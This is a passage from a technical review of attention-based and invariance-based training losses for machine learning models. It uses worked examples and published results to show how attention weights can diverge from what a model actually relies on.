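For comparison, they trained a network with several attention heads and counted an input as a cause if its average attention exceeded a threshold. The heads tended to spread their attention evenly, so the researchers added an entropy loss, −Σ a ln a. With two inputs, this loss is 0.69 for equal weights and zero if either input gets all the attention, so it makes attention sparse without favouring causes. The table shows the percentage of the time each method was wrong about whether an input was an actual cause. The gradient method counts an input as a cause if small changes in it strongly affect the predicted outcome.

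| Setting | Attention with entropy loss | Gradient | JACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, one possible cause | 48 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Random vectors, three possible causes | 47 | 41 | 4.5 |
| Random vectors, cause rarely active | 9.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Pushing a block | 39 | 22 | 13 |
| Simplified Breakout game | 16 | 10 | 3.6 |

In the first two settings, the possible causes are active about half the time, so attention did little better than guessing. In the third, they are active in less than 10% of cases, and always answering "no" would have worked about as well. These errors are for the best threshold in each setting. Chuck and colleagues note that an input can receive attention without affecting the output, although an input with zero attention cannot affect it. They add that their network was trained on far less data than large language models are, which could partly explain the poor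 result.

JACI also penalises inputs, so it would be wrong to conclude that sparsity fails. It hides the unselected inputs from the predictor, so a wrong selection raises the prediction error. An entropy loss on attention weights does not provide this check by itself. However, most of these tests measure whether a method detects when a known kind of influence is active, and they don't include a correlate that predicts the outcome better than the outcome's actual cause does.

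### Which small set a sparsity loss selects

In the two-input example, suppose training adds a penalty μ for each input the model uses. The log losses calculated earlier are 0.693 with no input, 0.325 with C, 0.199 with S and 0.119 with both. The model keeps both inputs if μ is below 0.08, only S if μ is between 0.08 and 0.49, and neither if μ is higher. It does not keep only C at any value of μ. Using S alone also does worse on the shifted test than using both inputs, so sparsity hurts performance in this example.

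Lei and colleagues reason that removing non-causal links should not make predictions worse. This is true if every input precedes the outcome and the inputs include an accurate record of every cause. Non-causal inputs then add no information about the outcome, so even a small sparsity penalty removes the links to them. Sparsity can help a real network in this case, because a limited training set always contains some accidental correlations. But S in the two-input example is an effect of the label and carries information that C lacks, so SPARTAN's condition on the prediction loss would keep the link to S.

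A sparsity loss can favour a correlate over the causes even when the causes predict just as well. Suppose one driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian crosses, the light is red or a bus pulls out, and a second driver brakes for the same three reasons a moment earlier. Predicting the first car's braking from its causes takes three links, but predicting it from the second car's braking takes only one. The sparsest accurate graph therefore contains only the correlate. Sparsity favours causes when the correlates are redundant and the causes are few, but whether these conditions hold cannot be determined from the records alone.

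### Relations that stay the same across environments

The other assumption requires data from several environments, such as recordings from different cities. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, assumes that the mechanism producing the label from its direct causes is the same in all of them, while everything else may change. The method tests every set T of inputs and accepts it if the label depends on those inputs in the same way in every environment:

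$$P^{e}(Y \mid X_T) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_T) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'$$

The method returns only the inputs that belong to every accepted set. If the assumption holds and the records include all the direct causes, the set of direct causes passes the test. The result then contains only direct causes, apart from errors due to limited data, but it may leave some out.

Suppose S agrees with the label 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another, perhaps because dashboard lights in the second city are often faulty. C agrees with the label 90% of the time in both. The last column of the table shows the effect when the share of cases with C = +1 also rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the second environment.

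| Inputs in the set | Probability compared | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 2, C also shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P(Y = +1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| C | P(Y = +1) if C = +1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S | P(Y = +1) if S = +1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| C and S | P(Y = +1) if C = +1 and S = −1 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

If only S changes, both the set containing C and the empty set pass. They have no input in common, so the method returns nothing. The change in S shows that S is unreliable, but not that C is needed. If the share of C = +1 also shifts, the label's overall frequency changes, so the empty set fails and the method returns C.

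Assuming a stable mechanism adds information that a single data source lacks. In the reversed world, S → Y → C, the same records could arise if the mechanism by which S produces the label had changed between the two cities. Invariant causal prediction assumes that this did not happen. If it did, the method would return C, which is the correlate in that world.

### Invariant risk minimisation

A photograph has no ready-made list of inputs to test. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a network Φ to compute features and a classifier β that uses them. With Rᵉ as the average loss in environment e and E as the number of environments, the objective is

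$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_e R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{such that } \beta \text{ minimises } R^e(\Phi,\cdot) \text{ in every environment}$$

The same classifier has to be the best one everywhere. This is hard to compute, so the practical version lets Φ produce the prediction itself and penalises it if multiplying it by some factor w would lower the loss in any one environment:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2} \right]$$

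In the two environments where only S changes, consider predictors whose log-odds are w_C C + w_S S. With log loss, only two of them have zero IRM penalty. One follows C with log-odds of 2.20, and the other gives every case even odds. IRM selects the one with the lower loss, so it finds C where invariant causal prediction returned nothing. But the best predictor for the combined data, which uses both inputs, has a log loss of 0.238, compared with 0.325 for C alone, and its penalty is only about 0.0006. The penalty therefore needs about 140 times the weight of the prediction loss before the predictor that uses only C has the lower total.

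*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the practical version can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems and can do worse than ordinary training. The two environments are an example if the model is trained to predict the label (+1 or −1) with a squared-error loss.

| Training | Predictor | Squared error in training | Squared error with S at random |
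|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.633 C + 0.321 S | 0.285 | 0.491 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.625 C + 0.331 S | 0.285 | 0.500 |
| Cause only | 0.8 C | 0.360 | 0.360 |

No rescaling improves the IRM predictor in either environment, so its penalty is exactly zero. It also has a lower error than the predictor based on C alone, so no value of λ makes IRM select the C-only predictor. The IRM predictor relies on S slightly more than the one from ordinary training does. The penalty checks only whether a single scaling factor fits both environments, and a mixture of cause and correlate can pass that check. Kamath and colleagues attribute the problem to this gap between the practical version of IRM and the full principle. They also found IRM extremely sensitive to which cases are sampled.

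### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski examine a setting with unlimited data and known environments. The label's relationship to some features is the same in every environment, while its relationship to d other features varies. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the network receives a linear mixture of them. They proved that the best solution of the IRM objective ignores the varying features if and only if there are more than d environments. For example, if a picture's background varies in 100 independent ways, IRM needs at least 101 environments to ignore it.

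An example with two training cities and two correlates shows why. In the first city, one correlate equals twice the label plus noise, and the other equals the label plus noise. In the second city, the two are swapped. Each correlate's relation to the label varies, but their sum always equals three times the label plus noise of the same size, so a predictor based on the sum satisfies the IRM constraint. If each noise term has variance 1 and the cause equals the label plus noise with variance 1, the sum alone is right 98% of the time and the cause alone 84%, so the IRM loss favors a predictor that uses the correlates. In a new city where both correlates have the opposite sign, predictions from the sum would almost always be wrong. A third training city could have revealed that the sum's relation to the label is not stable.

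The result is even less favourable for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the varying features on almost all the training data but uses them on cases that look unlike any training environment. With d = 100 and one choice of settings, it departs from the ideal predictor on at most four in a million training cases, so its penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained model. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training would find it.

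Similar theorems cover several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a later alternative, MRI, and tests it on coloured digits. In one version, the loss on the shifted test was 0.73 after ordinary training and 0.24 for an ideal predictor. IRM's loss was 0.69 or 0.47, depending on the optimiser, and MRI's was 0.40 or 0.29. With the weaker optimiser, IRM therefore did no better than guessing at even odds. These results favour MRI, but the digits have one obvious correlate, their colour, so the results do not cover the case of more correlates than environments. The logarithmic requirement in *Beyond identifiability* is more encouraging, but it rests on different assumptions and does not fix the IRM objective.

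### Combining invariance with a contrastive loss

A forecasting model should adapt to some differences between environments instead of ignoring them. For example, pedestrians in one city may walk closer together than in another. As Ahmadi and colleagues describe it, *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the hidden variables behind pedestrians' movements into three groups: causes that work the same way everywhere, features of local style, and spurious variables.

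The system treats recordings from different places as separate environments. An invariance loss discourages the forecasting model from using relations that hold in only some of them. A contrastive loss acts on a separate representation of style, bringing scenes with the same style together and moving scenes with different styles apart. Only the invariance loss is meant to remove correlates. The contrastive loss would separate styles equally well if the difference between two places were a correlate, such as how often dashboard lights fail. Ahmadi and colleagues add that the system represents each scene as a whole, so it does not show which road user influences which.

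## How attention weight and influence come apart inside a model

Many of the losses described so far act on attention weights to try to change how much each input influences the model's output. A model can satisfy such a loss by putting most of its attention on the labelled causes, while its output still depends on something else. The reasons lie in what happens to an input between its attention weight and the output.

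### From a weight to the output

An input's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) illustrates this with an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this effect in BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They wrote a head's output for position i as a weighted sum of transformed inputs:

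$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here α is the attention weight, the bracketed expression is the value vector, and the matrix W^O determines what the head passes to the rest of the network. They measured each input's contribution by the length of the vector αf(x).

Earlier researchers had found that BERT pays a lot of attention to the separator tokens that mark where a paragraph ends, but that changing this attention hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the more attention a separator received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so its contribution was small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also reduced the contribution of very common words by shortening their vectors rather than lowering their attention weights.

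Even a large contribution from a position may not come from the input originally there, because after the first layer each position can hold information from many inputs. Suppose a model with two layers receives the cause C and the correlate S. In the first layer, C's position attends to S and stores S's value next to C's, so it holds the pair (C, S). In the second layer, the position that makes the prediction puts all its attention on C's position, but the value matrix copies only the second number. The output is therefore S, even though the attention map shows 100% on the cause. Measuring the lengths of value vectors in the second layer would not reveal the problem, because the vector at C's position is long.

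Information can also bypass attention. A transformer adds each attention layer's output to the vector already at that position, through a residual connection. Language models make their prediction at the last position. Suppose S is the last input and its vector adds 3S to the log-odds. The attention layer puts 90% of its weight on C and 10% on S, which adds another 0.9C + 0.1S. The total is 0.9C + 3.1S, so the predicted label always follows S.

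### Ten heads with a misleading average

A layer sums the outputs of its heads. Researchers often average the attention weights over the heads to get a single attention map. This average counts a head that adds nothing to the sum as much as one that determines the output.

Suppose a layer has ten heads. Nine each put 99% of their attention on C but write nothing to the layer's output. The tenth puts 90% of its attention on S and is the only head that contributes to the output.

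| Heads | Weight on C | Weight on S | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine idle heads | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The tenth head | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.4 C + 3.6 S |
| Whole layer (average weights, total output) | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0.4 C + 3.6 S |

The average attention map gives C about nine times as much weight as S. But flipping S changes the predicted probability of Y = +1 by 0.94, while flipping C changes it by 0.02. The model is right 95% of the time on ordinary data and 50% when S is random, the same as a model that uses only S.

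Causal Attention Tuning averages attention over all heads and layers, so its hinge loss would be zero here, even with a target ratio of 2. Training could also produce such a layer. If the nine idle heads start with equal weights on C and S, the average ratio is 0.85 and the loss is 1.15. Moving the idle heads' attention to C brings the loss to zero without changing any predictions. The added loss then no longer affects the tenth head, and the prediction loss still favours a layer that follows S when the inputs disagree.

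### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first debated the gap between attention weight and influence when asking whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, changing the weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this in 2019 on networks with a bidirectional recurrent encoder followed by one attention layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diagnoses in hospital notes.

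"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with how much the model's output changed when one word at a time was left out. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), averaged between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. Agreement with gradients was similarly weak, but it rose considerably when a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent one. On IMDb film reviews, for example, it rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This supports the explanation that attention maps mislead when positions already contain information from other words.

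Jain and Wallace replaced the learned attention weights in trained models. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, and the prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the learned attention was mainly on "waste", but an alternative set of weights put it on "was" and gave the same prediction. In hospital notes from patients with diabetes, however, changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away.

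These replacement tests show that a prediction often does not depend on one particular pattern of weights, but the highlighted word may still influence it. If the encoder has copied the information from "waste" to every position, any set of weights leads to the same prediction, and deleting "waste" could still change it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but objected to the replacement tests because Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model outputs one number, so many sets of weights can unsurprisingly give the same result, but there may be no trained model that would produce those weights.

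They therefore trained a complete second model to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words:

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how much their attention differs, and λ sets how much that difference counts. On four datasets, the second model matched the original's F1 score while its attention differed by 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. These differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found for individual texts.

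Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention weights contain useful information. They trained a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours and combines the words using weights supplied from outside the network. The table shows F1 scores.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
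| Recurrent, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were the best guide on three datasets and practically tied for best on the fourth. Weights from the imitating models were usually much worse, although this test used more extreme imitators than those that had matched the original's F1 score. Some datasets, especially SST, are also poor tests of attention, because the recurrent network does nearly as well on them with uniform weights.

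The simple network's results show that attention found words that predict the label, but a correlate predicts the label too. In the two-input example, weights that favour S would also guide the simple network well. The test therefore does not show what the recurrent network relied on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. They concluded that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that the imitating models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Those models matter even more for attention losses because they show that training can change a network's attention substantially while its predictions stay almost the same.

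How much a model relies on attention also depends on the kind of word it is predicting. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) changed the attention of a German-to-English translation model one output word at a time. They shuffled the weights, made them uniform, or removed the most attended source word. At least one of these changes left the output the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. The model can often predict a function word from the English words before it, but it usually needs the German source to predict a content word. When all the attention was set to zero, no content words stayed the same, and the only function words that did were commas.

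### Measuring contributions instead of weights

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure accounts for part of the difference between attention weight and influence, because it combines the weight with what the head writes. For a layer with several heads, they add up each input's contributions across the heads, then measure the length of the sum. In the ten-head example, this gives 0.4 for C and 3.6 for S, which matches their effects on the log-odds.

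They also tried the measure on German-to-English translation. For each English word, they took the German word with the largest contribution and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with contributions and 29.8% with attention weights alone. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 60.4% with contributions and 68.5% with weights. The comparison assumes that the model uses the words a person would pair up, so it is indirect evidence about influence.

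A vector's length also doesn't capture its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and later layers may not respond to a vector's direction. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a measure that also multiplies each component of the value vector by the gradient of the predicted token's score, so a component that doesn't affect this score adds nothing to the measure. However, the gradient describes only small changes, so the measure can still miss the effect of removing a word.

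### Tests on newer language models

The early tests mostly used recurrent networks, but newer work finds similar gaps between attention weight and influence in transformers that generate text. Dangal and Shakya (2026) suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help models carry information across a sentence. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, they tested this by adding a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every layer and head, before the softmax.

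With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Retrieval from the context did not improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no effect, OPT-1.3B showed gains and losses that roughly cancelled out, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, although that result rests on two random seeds. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions over distances of 40 to 80 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help through the information the model computes at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive.

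The evidence for this conclusion has gaps. The increase in attention was small in absolute terms, from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014 per token. The researchers confirmed this increase only at a distance of five tokens, but looked for its effects at distances of up to 90. An average effect near zero could also hide changes in individual predictions, as it did in the traffic and distraction tests.

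Models can behave differently even when their attention is similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a certain word, which models sometimes disobey. In cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in the few heads that matter, as in the ten-head example.

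Two models can also attend similarly while responding differently to the same words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts. The models' agreement on the effects of deleting text was 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words, while their agreement on attention stayed mostly the same. The effect of a deletion in one model was a good predictor of the size of its effect in another, but not of whether it pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no". Deleting a single word often has a small effect, which makes agreement harder to detect, so noise may explain some of the drop. Still, high agreement between two models' attention is poor evidence that the same words influence both.

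Some deletion tests treat each word's importance score as the probability of keeping the word, then measure how much the output changes. Huang and Chan point out that a method with higher scores keeps more words and can look more faithful for that reason alone. Raw attention weights over 100 words average 0.01, so a test that used them unscaled would keep only about one word. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

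The researchers also separate two effects of hiding a word. If the model recomputes its attention, the output can change because the word's content is missing or because attention has moved to other words. If they keep the original attention weights fixed, any change comes mainly from the missing content. An attention loss that looks successful under fixed weights might therefore look different when the model recomputes its attention, as it does in normal use.

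### Supervising one measure and checking others

The most direct evidence on attention losses comes from Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. Explanation regularisation is their name for training a classifier with an added loss that compares an importance score for each word with the words people consider relevant. Earlier studies usually measured success with the same score they had supervised, but Ferreira and colleagues also checked scores that were not used in training.

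They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer for long texts, to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. A heuristic supplied the relevant words for the 6,920 training sentences. The added loss was the average absolute difference between the model's scores and this target. In separate experiments, they supervised three kinds of score:

- Top-layer attention is the average over heads of the last layer's weights, taken from the position that makes the prediction.
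- Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, mixed with the identity matrix to allow for residual connections.
- Input × gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the model's output with respect to it.

The independent checks used two more detailed methods, ALTI and DecompX. ALTI includes value vectors, residual connections and normalisation, and combines the results over all layers. DecompX follows each word's contribution through the whole network, including the feed-forward parts that come after attention. In the unsupervised model, removing words by their ALTI or DecompX scores changed the output in ways closer to what was expected than removing them by the other scores, so the researchers trusted these two methods more.

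The table shows how well each score separated relevant words from others on held-out sentences from the same dataset. A value of 100 is perfect, and random scores would get 50. "Joint" training adds the two losses in the usual way. "Constrained" training minimises the classification loss while keeping the added loss close to its minimum.

| Supervised score | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
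|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Input × gradient, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Top-layer attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

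Joint supervision of top-layer attention raised the attention score from 35.6 to 78.6 but barely changed the DecompX score. Constrained training raised the attention score to 87.6 but left DecompX slightly below its original value. ALTI rose by 5.5 points with joint training and 9.3 with constrained training. The model may have come to rely somewhat more on the relevant words, but ALTI also uses the top layer's attention weights, so part of the rise may come directly from the supervision.

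Ferreira and colleagues found that supervising top-layer attention improved agreement with the relevant words only in that layer. They conclude that the model reduced the loss by changing its last attention map, while lower layers continued to mix in information from other words. Similarly, in the earlier two-layer example, the last map points to C while the output depends on S.

Joint supervision of rollout failed in another way. The added loss stayed at 0.064, twice the lowest value the researchers could reach, and no score changed much. They had chosen the training settings by classification loss, which favoured models whose added loss stayed high. When they forced the added loss down, all the scores improved, including the independent ones. On a small set of Yelp reviews, constrained training also raised the rollout score from 37.1 to 69.4 and the unsupervised input × gradient score from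 51.5 to 58.8.

Constraining rollout lowered the F1 score on the held-out film sentences from 93.0 to 90.8, whereas constraining top-layer attention gave 93.4. If a model can satisfy a loss by changing only its last attention map, the loss has little effect on what the model computes and so does little harm to its performance. A developer who compared only supervised scores and accuracy would prefer constraining top-layer attention, even though it changed reliance least.

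The experiment covers one model and one task. It compares importance scores but does not measure how the supervised models respond to word removal. The researchers checked the scores against word removal only in the ordinary model, and they could be less accurate after attention supervision has changed the network. The training did not use DecompX, so it did not specifically reward misleading DecompX scores.

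### Designs that narrow the gap

A loss can supervise contributions instead of attention weights. C²DLM partly does this by scaling attention by the length of the value vectors. In the ten-head example, this would reveal the model's reliance on S if the idle heads had short value vectors. If their vectors were long but the output matrix W^O erased them, C²DLM's measure would still be higher for C. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure includes the output matrix, so it would reveal the reliance on S in both cases. In the two-layer example, neither measure would detect that C's position contains information about S.

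Supervising all layers together partly addresses that problem. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, so half of each position's score stays in place. In the two-layer example, half of the predicting position's score goes to C's position in the second layer, and half of that goes to S in the first layer. The final scores are 25% for C, 25% for S and 50% for the predicting position itself. Rollout thus detects the path from S, but it still assigns C a score as high as S's, even though the output depends only on S. It also ignores value vectors, and if it averages over heads, its scores can be misleading for the ten-head layer too.

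ALTI and DecompX avoid more of these errors but need much more computation. Ferreira and colleagues could not run either method on long film reviews, even two at a time on a large graphics processor, and used both only for checking. They suggest looking for more accurate scores that need little enough computation to use in training.

Hard masks remove an input instead of lowering its score. Jain and Wallace note that when a model uses only a few selected inputs, those inputs are responsible for the output by construction. The mask's effect depends on where it is applied. In the two-layer example, hiding S from the second layer changes nothing, because S's value is already stored at C's position. Hiding S before the first layer makes its influence exactly zero, whatever the attention weights and value vectors are.

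That guarantee holds for a fixed mask, but a model usually has to choose its own mask for a new, unlabeled case, and that choice can reveal the hidden input. For example, a selector could read S and show the predictor C when S is +1 and a blank when S is −1. The predictor never receives S, but it can infer S from whether C is visible. To prevent this, the selector must choose without using the inputs it hides, or a developer must check how the whole system, including the selector, responds when S changes.

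## Whether the gains come from better attention

Most papers on attention losses report higher accuracy and credit it to better attention. But an added loss also changes training in other ways, and can, for example, keep a network from fitting the training data as closely. To test whether better attention caused a gain, researchers can replace the information about which inputs matter with nonsense, keep the rest of the loss, and train again. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) did this with HINT and SCR, two losses for visual question answering (VQA), and the gains remained.

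### HINT and SCR

In VQA, a network answers questions about pictures, and it can often guess the answer from the wording. Asked about the colour of some bananas, it may answer "yellow" even if the picture shows green ones. VQA-CP rearranges the dataset VQA v2 so that each type of question has different common answers in training and testing, which makes such guesses fail. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test.

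Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, wanted networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. They used records of people who saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These records cover about 6% of the dataset. The network, UpDn, receives a picture as a list of regions, most of which contain an object, and uses attention to combine them. HINT gives each region a human importance score, which is high if people sharpened the region more than the rest of the picture. It also computes the network's sensitivity α to each region by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The loss compares the two rankings:

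$$L = \sum_{(r,\,r')\ \text{misranked}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{prediction}}$$

Suppose people rank a banana above the table it lies on, but the network's sensitivity is 0.2 for the banana and 0.5 for the table. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss, and it adds nothing once the banana's sensitivity is higher than the table's.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss directly to attention weights. This gave 39.4% accuracy on VQA-CP, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training and 46.7% for HINT. They also hid one region at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. Attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.10 with this change, and gradients had 0.48. They concluded that later layers can ignore what attention selects, whereas a gradient depends on the whole network.

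Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a network can rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. In their example, a man is eating a banana, and the network relies on the banana but answers "hot dog", which is more common in training. Their method, SCR, starts with six regions that probably matter and adds two terms to the loss. The first requires at least one of these regions to affect the correct answer as much as any other region in the picture. The second takes up to five wrong answers that the network scores above the correct one and makes them less sensitive to that region.

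SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP when the six regions came from people's written explanations and 48.5% when they came only from the nouns in the question and answer. The noun-based regions included only 57% of the objects chosen from the explanations, so the gain seemed to depend little on the quality of the cues.

### The negative case analysis

Shrestha and colleagues trained UpDn with HINT and SCR, using several kinds of cue. The irrelevant cues were 1 minus each human score. The random cues were numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed or redrawn for every pass through the data. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five runs. For the last column, they trained separate networks on VQA v2, where the common answers stay the same between training and test.

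| Added loss and cues | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, shifted test | VQA v2, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
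| SCR, changing random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The choice of cues made a difference of at most 0.2 points on the shifted test. Networks trained with human cues and those trained with other cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to the fall in training accuracy. They argue that the added losses weaken the network's bias toward answers that were common in training, which helps when other answers are common in the test. Results by question type support this explanation. With human cues, accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and 70.3% with SCR, while accuracy on the other types changed by less than two percentage points. With fixed random cues, yes/no accuracy rose even more, to 66.9% with HINT and 74.7% with SCR.

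If forgetting is enough, a loss without any cues should work as well. The researchers therefore added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p,\, y) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(p,\, 0)$$

BCE is log loss applied to each possible answer separately, where p contains the network's scores and y the correct ones. Fine-tuning with this penalty on just 1% of the training cases raised accuracy to 48.9%. Yet the penalty does not change which answer the loss favours. If "no" is right in 60% of similar training cases and "yes" in 40%, the loss with λ = 1 is lowest when their scores are 0.3 and 0.2, so "no" still scores higher. The gain therefore probably comes from disturbing a network that stops training before it reaches this minimum.

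Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a network would not lose so much training accuracy if it really used the picture. This is plausible for VQA, where the picture should determine the answer, but it is not true in general. In the two-input example, switching from the correlate to the cause lowers training accuracy.

Among correct answers, the most influential region was one of the three most relevant regions in 29.8% of cases with HINT and 19.8% with SCR when they were trained with human cues. A random choice would achieve about 8% with 36 regions per picture, the number Wu and Mooney used. Both shares were also higher than with irrelevant or random cues, so human cues improved grounding even though accuracy did not reflect this. The rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and human importance was also higher with human cues for HINT (0.10, compared with at most 0.06 for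 the other cues), but not for SCR (0.03, compared with 0.06 for irrelevant cues). Both measures use gradients, which HINT and SCR train directly, and Ferreira and colleagues showed that a supervised score can improve without much change in what the network relies on.

Overall accuracy may also hide a small benefit of human cues. On questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues, 46.4% with irrelevant cues and 45.1% with random cues. But the penalty without cues scored 47.8%, so these gaps may only show that irrelevant and random cues lowered accuracy.

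### When attention does affect accuracy

Attention can still have a large effect on VQA accuracy, despite these results. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights in a trained UpDn network, using GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions that lists the objects needed to answer each one. Random attention lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and attention on the listed objects raised it by 8.0.

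The gain of 8.0 points may overstate the benefit of attending to the right part of the picture. When a question asks about an object that is not in the picture, the "correct" attention covers up to 20 objects that often appear with it, and this spread could help the network answer "no". The object lists are also unavailable for new pictures.

Chen and colleagues changed the attention of a trained network and showed that its answers depend on attention. Shrestha and colleagues instead changed the cues during training and let the network compute its own attention. They showed that the gain did not depend on the information in the cues. Training with random cues does not produce random attention, because the prediction loss still shapes the network. The studies also used different tests, and only VQA-CP reversed which answers were common between training and testing.

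Both effects can occur in a single model. The table shows the effect of replacing the learned attention in the two-input example and leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. For random attention, the weight on the correlate S is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Attention | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, S at random |
|---|---|---|
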